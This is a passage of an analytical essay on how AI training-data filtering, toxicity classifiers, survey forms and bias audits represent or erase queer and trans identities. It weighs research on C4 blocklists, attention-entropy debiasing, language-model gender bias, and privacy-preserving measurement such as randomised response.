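The builders of C4 wanted to avoid pornography and abuse, and a blocklist that spared every harmless document about lesbians would have served that purpose better, so the removal of such documents doesn't show that anyone needed queerness to look dirty. For Shah, "dirty" refers to stigma and contagion, while engineers call data dirty when it has errors, duplicates or missing values. Hobbs can cite Shah's chapter for the idea that AI treats queerness as contamination, but not as evidence that systems "often" discard queer identities,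 because Shah did not audit any deleted records.

Shah would probably reply that better filters don't solve the problem, because they keep the ideal of clean data. In the chapter's three proposals, Shah therefore calls for a different kind of AI, in which collective, incomplete and ambiguous data is valued.

### Sex, insults, rarity and fluidity

Filters remove queer text from training data for reasons mostly unrelated to the fluidity of queer identities, although Hobbs's sentence about discarded identities follows a claim that queerness is fluid and resists categories. A gay man whose label has never changed fits a single fixed class, but a blocklist would still remove his essay on same-sex marriage, and a toxicity classifier might still flag "I am gay".

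Dodge and colleagues searched for words including "gay", "non-binary" and "trans", and the five most associated with removal were all about sexual orientation, including the one for the straight majority. If fluidity were the main cause, one would expect "non-binary" to be at greater risk than "gay". A blocklist does not sort words by axis, unlike the benchmark whose makers left "queer" out of their averages because it belonged to two axes.

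Fluidity does play a part in two ways. First, the meaning of a reclaimed slur varies, and a single weight per word can't represent that, though this is variation in the word and not necessarily in anyone's identity. Second, some queer words are rare because people invented them to escape the existing categories, as they did with "xe" as an alternative to "he" and "she". But the tokenizer splits "xe" because it is rare, just as it splits an unusual surname, and more examples would help with both.

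The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training a toxicity classifier on better examples might keep Robin's blog post from being removed, but it won't add a missing option to a form.

### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter text, including protecting queer people. Dodge and colleagues found that most of the removed documents they read about lesbians were sexual or offensive. A model trained on all the removed documents might learn to associate the word "lesbian" mainly with pornography, which would harm lesbians more than training on fewer documents about them.

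Veloso and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among models trained on the 25 data mixtures, those that predicted queer slang better tended to show more bias on WinoQueer. The correlation was −0.34 (negative because lower bits per byte mean better prediction), but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship. Their explanation is that web text with queer slang often includes hostile text about queer people, and a model learns both.

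They then trained one model further on harmless sentences from SLAyiNG. Its bits per byte fell from 1.61 to 1.34, and they report that its bias score also fell. This suggests that training on more queer text doesn't have to increase bias, depending on which text is used. But the bias score was very sensitive to the training settings. Across the five learning rates they tried, it ranged from 54.9 to 36.7 overall and from 33.2 to 1.1 for "gay", so some of the apparent improvement may come from an unstable benchmark.

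Filtering has a drawback even when it removes the right documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which models trained on filtered text were worse at recognising toxic text. A model trained on little homophobic text may be less likely to produce it, but also less useful to a moderator who wants to find it. Developers can instead mark suspicious text without deleting it, and use the marks later. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta did something like this for Llama 3. Marking keeps Robin's post in the dataset, along with a lot of genuine abuse that someone has to deal with later.

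Blocklists are also cheap to run, and anyone can read them. Dodge and colleagues knew which list had been used to filter C4, so they could rebuild the dataset without it and identify the harmless documents that had been removed. Private classifiers may make fewer mistakes about queer text, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

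## Ways to represent identity without exclusive labels, and the case for refusing them

Organisations that don't want to force people into exclusive classes can change the questions they ask, the models they train or the tests they run. They can also stop recording identities, which some queer writers think is the only real solution.

### Multiple-choice questions

The simplest change is to let people tick every word that applies. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Respondents could tick several genders and orientations or describe themselves in their own words. They said separately whether they were transgender, so Robin could have answered every question truthfully.

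The 73 people gave 82 answers about gender and 92 about orientation. If everyone gave at least one answer, at most nine people chose more than one gender and at most 19 chose more than one orientation. Being able to choose more than one therefore made little difference to most respondents. But 14 people ticked "straight or heterosexual" and only 13 were not LGBTQ+, so at least one person was both straight and LGBTQ+. A form that treated the two as mutually exclusive would have misclassified that person.

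Most of this detail disappeared in the statistical analysis, which compared LGBTQ+ people with everyone else, and trans people with people who were not trans. LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot in a given situation (95% interval from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely). Separate estimates for each orientation would have been almost useless, since only two people had ticked "demisexual". A flexible form still lets someone with the original answers group them differently later.

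An empty tick box could mean "no" or that the person stopped reading. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that people say yes to more items when they have to answer yes or no to each one. A yes-or-no list is therefore more informative, but it takes longer to fill in.

In a 2021 Queer in AI survey of 142 people, trans respondents rated their satisfaction with gender forms at only 2.6 out of 5. *Rebuilding Trust*, which summarises the survey, doesn't specify which forms they had in mind, so it isn't clear how satisfied trans people are with any particular design.

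### Free text and how researchers code it

A blank text box on a form lets people use words that the form's designer has never heard of. But researchers who want to count the answers have to sort them into groups. *Counting the Countless*, a 2019 essay by Os Keyes, argues that this brings the categories back. Someone has to decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong together, and whether to count trans women with other women.

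Here are five invented answers, coded in two ways:

| Written answer | One code each | Several codes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| woman | woman | woman |
| trans woman | trans | woman, trans |
| bigender | non-binary | bigender |
| queer, trans and non-binary | trans | queer, trans, non-binary |
| I don't use labels | other | declines labels |

The first method counts one woman and the second counts two. Each counts one person as non-binary, but they count different people, so anybody who saw only the totals for "non-binary" would think the methods agreed.

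Keyes says that quantitative methods assume "neatly distinguishable buckets of values". Coders do need a rule for who belongs in each group, but the groups can overlap, as they do in multi-label classification. Overlapping codes still require judgement. Some bigender people consider themselves non-binary and others don't, so a coder may be wrong whether or not they also code a bigender person as non-binary. A researcher could avoid some of this guesswork by offering a blank box and then asking people which broader groups they want to be counted in.

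It also helps to keep the original answers so that others can recode them, and to have two people code them independently and report how often they agree. But an unusual description can identify the person who wrote it, so publishing the original answers may not be safe.

Coding free-text answers can also take a lot of time. Hobbs and colleagues asked people to explain their use of chatbots in their own words. Nine researchers coded the replies independently, producing 1,852 codes, and the analysis took about two months. Short answers about gender would be much quicker to code, but Common Voice has around 100,000 English speakers. A language model could code their answers with little human effort, though it might confuse non-binary gender with sexuality, as Llama 2 did.

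Sheppard and colleagues suggest that speech datasets may not need strict gender categories, because voices vary so much within each gender. They are right about training speech recognition, which needs recordings and transcripts but no gender labels. But an engineer who wants to check whether the software makes more mistakes for trans women needs to know which speakers are trans women.

### Reducing bias without a list of identity words

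Many methods for making toxicity classifiers fairer, including the one that Lucas Dixon and colleagues used, start with a list of identity words. If the list leaves out "agender", the method does nothing for agender people. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, propose a method that doesn't need a list. (Giuseppe Attanasio also led the later study of Common Voice's "other" speakers.)

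The method changes how a model uses attention. Most modern language models represent each token using information from the tokens around it, and attention weights determine how much each of them contributes. The weights for one token add up to 1. A classifier that has learned to treat "gay" as a sign of hate may put nearly all of that word's weight on the word itself, leaving almost none for the rest of the sentence.

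Entropy measures how widely the attention is spread:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$. To take a simplified example, suppose that "queer" appears in a sentence of four tokens. If it puts 0.85 of its attention on itself and 0.05 on each of the others, its entropy is about 0.59. If it puts 0.25 on each token, its entropy is about 1.39, the maximum for four tokens.

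During training, the method rewards high entropy by subtracting it from the loss:

$$L = L_C - \alpha \sum_\ell H^\ell$$

Here $L_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $H^\ell$ is the average entropy in layer $\ell$ of the model, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Because this term applies to every token, nobody has to guess in advance which words will cause problems.

Attanasio and colleagues tried the method on BERT and compared it with an existing method that uses a list. They tested both on artificial sentences in which each identity word appeared equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. The scores below are the probability, in percent, that a model rates a random hateful sentence as more hateful than a random harmless one containing the same identity word, so guessing would score 50.

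| Test | Identity words tested | Ordinary BERT | List method | Attention method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 12 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 18 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Hate speech, English | 50 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 74.3 |

They also removed "woman" and "women" from the 24 words that the list method used for English misogyny. Its score fell from 78.1 to 68.6, which is worse than doing nothing. This is good evidence that a list-based method can fail badly when its list is missing words.

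The evidence that the attention method helps queer people is weaker. The two misogyny tests used only words for women, and all the Italian scores are close to chance. The third test included words such as "gay", "queer" and "nonbinary", and the attention method scored best of the three methods. But this score measures only how well a model ranks sentences, and a moderator needs the model to decide which sentences to remove.

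On that measure the result was poor. Software that called every sentence in the third test hateful would have an F1 of 66.7 for hateful sentences and an average F1 of 33.3 across both classes. The attention method got 67.5 and 40.1, so it must have flagged most of the harmless sentences too, probably because 88% of the training tweets were hateful, which made "hateful" a safe guess. Ordinary BERT had a better average, 50.2. Unless engineers raised the score at which the attention method flags a sentence, it would probably still remove a post that said "I am gay".

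Testing the method also still requires a list of identity words. Attanasio and colleagues could measure the bias only by inserting known identity words into sentences, so they would have missed a problem with any unlisted word. As a partial solution, they suggest finding the words with the lowest entropy in an ordinary trained model. For the third dataset these were mostly slurs, including two for gay men and lesbians, along with "okay" and "shut". They warn that such a list may miss harmful words and include harmless ones.

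*Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) builds on this work by adjusting attention after training, which takes less compute than retraining the model. As its title suggests, spreading attention more widely may not always be best.

### Models in which identity can change

In *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, Lu, Kay and McKee argue that a model trained on fixed labels preserves both the categories and the inequalities that go with them, because the people it classifies cannot change it. They want models to represent identity as "autopoiesis" instead, a term from biology for a system that continually produces itself.

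They sketch two technical approaches, multilevel optimization and relational learning. Multilevel optimization places one learning process inside another, so the inner process could learn a task using the current categories while the outer one revised those categories. Relational learning represents people through their relationships instead of as separate lists of attributes. For example, a discussion site might let Robin correct the groups its software inferred, and use many such corrections to redraw the groups for everyone.

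Lu, Kay and McKee leave many questions about these proposals open. If the groups keep changing, a lower error rate for a group this year may only mean that different people are in it. The software also has to keep collecting information about people to update how it represents them. *Identities are not Interchangeable* suggests asking people for their labels again from time to time, which is less ambitious but avoids constant monitoring.

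### An audit designed from Butler's theory

Researchers can also use queer theory to decide what a bias test should measure. For *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Franziska Hafner, Ana Valdivia and Luc Rocher drew three requirements from Judith Butler's work. A model should not equate gender with biological sex. It should have learned what all gender words mean and should not associate any of them with harmful stereotypes.

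The team tested 16 openly available models with between 60.5 million and 70.6 billion parameters: four versions each of GPT-2, T5 and Llama, and two each of RoBERTa and Mistral. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and recorded the probability it gave each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". They did this for ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female.

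No model ever gave any of the other five endings a higher probability than both "a man" and "a woman". The team calculated a score for how strongly each model favored the conventional ending, such as "a man" after "testosterone". The score was positive for every model, ranging from 0.42 for the smallest T5 to 3.22 for Mixtral, a Mistral model with 46.7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.89. But the larger models were mostly newer and had different training data, so size may not be the only cause.

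The score is hard to interpret. The formula in the paper subtracts six logarithms from another logarithm, which would give a large positive number even for a model with no preference. The published scores are too small to have come from that formula, so the team probably averaged the six first. There is also no obvious ideal score. Most people with a prostate are men, so a model that had learned this fact would also get a positive score. The danger is that software will apply this pattern to an individual and treat a trans woman as having no prostate to examine.

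For the second requirement, the team compared the gender words with 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The largest T5 gave all five trans and gender-diverse endings lower probabilities than a typical random noun. Mixtral did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The team suggests that T5 may not have learned that these words refer to people, but a rare word can also get a low probability when a model has learned its meaning. T5 was trained on C4, whose blocklist may have made the words rarer, though this test can't show whether it did.

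The last test paired sentence openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with 110 illnesses, 40 mental and 70 physical. Compared with "a man", the trans and gender-diverse words consistently raised the probability of mental illnesses more than that of physical ones. "A woman" had this effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. Body dysmorphia was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times. The list did not include gender dysphoria, a diagnosis that many trans people receive, so some models may have confused the two terms.

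The team worries that medical software could attribute a trans patient's physical symptoms to mental illness, although they tested no software with patients. Their use of Butler affected what they found, because a test with only "man" and "woman" would have missed this pattern. They still needed a list of seven gender words and pairs of opposites such as testosterone and oestrogen. It is possible to criticise categories and use them in the same study, as McCall's intercategorical researchers do.

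### Shah's three proposals

Shah makes three proposals for changing the basic design of AI, all of them deliberately speculative.

The first is to treat information as coming from a collective instead of from individuals. In many networks, accounts with lots of connections attract still more, so a few become the authorities. Shah would value information because many people created it together, rather than because many passed it on. Shah's claim that most AI follows the existing pattern is too broad. The pattern fits some recommendation systems, but language models don't learn this way.

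Part of this proposal could be built now. A queer community could own a collection of writing and release it under a shared name, with no profiles of the contributors. That would make it harder to single anyone out, but also harder for one person to withdraw their work later. If nothing linked a text to its writer, researchers could not use the collection to check how well software works for a group such as Black trans people. Shah also wants networks judged by the emotional intensity of their connections instead of their scale, but it is much less clear how an engineer would measure that intensity.

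Shah's second proposal is to accept gaps in the data. People may leave data out deliberately to protect themselves, and Shah wants AI to stop making decisions when it has no data about someone. This is the easiest of the three proposals to build, since engineers already know how to make a classifier give no answer when its confidence is low. Uber's identity check could have passed unrecognised drivers to a human reviewer instead of locking them out. But withholding a decision only helps if the person gets a fair alternative. If a bank's software doesn't assess Robin's loan application and no person reviews it either, Robin doesn't get the loan.

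The third proposal is Shah's "promiscuous" AI, which would be less faithful to its data. Shah imagines forgetful data, irrational algorithms, and connections that suggest a future instead of describing the present. It is easy to delete answers from a database after five years, for example, but harder to remove what a trained model has learned from them.

Chatbots already have some randomness, since they usually choose among several probable words. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher point out that over millions of conversations, this could make less common genders more visible. But a model that strongly associates "nonbinary" with mental illness will still repeat that association much of the time. Irrational algorithms may be welcome in art or fiction, but they are unsuitable for tasks such as calculating a dose of oestrogen.

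### The case for refusing to take part

Keyes argues that data science is incompatible with queer life, and especially with trans life. For Keyes, being trans involves choosing one's own path, and what it means can vary with time and context. Keyes defines data science as the quantitative analysis of large amounts of data for making decisions, and objects to each part of this definition because counting requires standard answers, large amounts of data require constant collection, and people with power use the decisions to control how others live.

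Keyes borrows the legal scholar Dean Spade's idea of "administrative violence", in which institutions make people fit narrow categories to meet their basic needs. To change the name and gender on a phone account, a trans person may need a new identity document, which may require a doctor's letter, which may require the right symptoms. Even if the change is approved, several organisations now have a record that the person is trans, and adding a third gender to the form would not remove those records.

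Keyes therefore distrusts reform. After the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini showed that face analysis software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women more often, she recommended more diverse training data. Keyes replies that software that guesses gender from faces harms trans people however diverse its data, and that better face recognition mainly helps the police track people they already target. Keyes recommends refusing to take part whenever possible, and hopes for a "radical data science" that lets people control their own data, but admits to still working out how to achieve it.

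The argument is persuasive about software that guesses gender from faces, since its purpose is to put people in categories without asking them. It is less persuasive as a case against all counting, because an anonymous survey of trans patients doesn't control anyone in the same way. Keyes also cites the much higher rates of suicide and self-harm among trans people as evidence of how society treats them, and finding those rates required asking people whether they were trans. Gamson's dilemma, that the same categories support both oppression and political power, applies here.

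Other writers share many of Keyes's concerns but want to change data collection instead of refusing it. Data Smart Schools' *Queer data & queering data* (2021) describes this approach in notes on a 2020 article by Bo Ruberg and Spencer Ruelos. Ruberg and Ruelos studied answers from 178 people who were not heterosexual or not cisgender, most of whom said their understanding of their sexuality had shifted over time. In response, they called for better questions but accepted that some queer lives will not fit any form.

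Some people already refuse to use AI. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) is based on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), they rated how often they used generative AI at 1.53 on average. The researchers had invited both supporters and opponents of AI, but they don't claim the group is representative. As the title suggests, an artist can object to AI because of how companies use art, regardless of which categories the software contains.

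Refusing to use chatbots is also harder for people without supportive friends or a good therapist. Some LGBTQ+ people told Hobbs and colleagues that chatbots might be less biased than the people they knew offline.

### Attitudes to AI in the United States

The best evidence on how common distrust is comes from a survey described in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025). Oliver Haimson and three colleagues asked people how they felt about AI, including whether it would improve their lives or jobs and whether they planned to use it. Non-binary people had the most negative attitudes. Trans people were more negative than cisgender people, women more than men, and disabled people more than non-disabled people. Black participants were more positive than white participants.

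*Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports a survey of 742 people that combined a representative sample with extra trans, non-binary, disabled and racial minority participants. The extra participants make comparisons between groups more reliable, but a simple average of all 742 answers would not describe the country. The article's description of the survey as nationally representative is therefore not quite right.

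In The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, Haimson suggests that non-binary people were the most negative because being non-binary is "really about rejecting categorization", whereas AI works by putting things into boxes. The survey results don't test this interpretation, but researchers could do so by asking people how much they object to being categorised and checking whether the answers account for the gap between non-binary people and everyone else.

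This may not be the main explanation. Women and disabled people were also more negative, and most of them presumably don't reject categories. Black people have often been the victims of classification errors, yet Black participants were more positive. Many people also use "non-binary" as a label they like, not as a rejection of labels. When Hobbs and colleagues asked LGBTQ+ people why they avoided chatbots, the concerns included privacy, flattery and harmful effects on thinking.

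### Measuring discrimination without exposing people

If everyone refused to state their identity, nobody could calculate whether software made more mistakes about queer people. A worker whose manager sent a homophobic email can prove discrimination without statistics, but an applicant rejected by hiring software usually can't, because the unfairness may show up only in a comparison of many applicants. Co-liberative Computing, a website that summarises Kevin Guyan's book *Queer Data*, says that turning people's experiences into data can push institutions to admit problems they would otherwise overlook, but that institutions may also collect the data and change nothing.

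But records that help detect discrimination can also identify queer people. Data & Society, a research institute, notes that signs of queerness in unprotected data can expose people to surveillance and data breaches, and describes refusal as a "strategic invisibility". Where homosexuality is a crime, a leaked list of gay users would be far more dangerous than an inaccurate error rate.

A dataset can put trans people at risk even if it has no label for them. In Scientific American, Keyes warned that US census data endangered trans children. The census has no question about being trans, but it records everyone under one of two exclusive labels, male or female. If someone linked a child's records from two censuses, taken ten years apart, and found that the label had changed, they could guess that the child was trans. Keyes's article called on the Census Bureau to improve its anonymisation, a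 kind of reform that *Counting the Countless* treats with suspicion.

Researchers can sometimes measure discrimination without recording anyone's identity. For a study published in 2011, the sociologist András Tilcsik sent pairs of invented applications to 1,769 American employers and mentioned a role in a gay student organisation in one of each pair. Of the applications that mentioned the role, 7.2% led to an invitation to interview, compared with 11.5% of the others. Tilcsik still used the category "gay", but no real gay applicant had to disclose anything. Researchers can test hiring software the same way, and could mention several identities in one application. The method doesn't work for speech recognition, which needs recordings of real voices.

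Another technique, randomised response, hides individual answers while still allowing an estimate for the group. Suppose 10,000 people each toss a coin in private. Those who get heads say truthfully whether they are trans. Those who get tails toss again, and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person. If a share $p$ of them are trans, the expected share of "yes" answers is

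$$0.25 + 0.5p$$

so the researcher can subtract 0.25 from the observed share and double the result.

The coin-toss method works badly for small groups. If half the people were trans, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. If 1% were trans, the margin would be about 1.7 points, so the estimate could easily be zero or below. A direct question would have a margin of only 0.2 points if everyone answered honestly. To get the same precision with coin tosses, the researcher would need more than 700,000 people.
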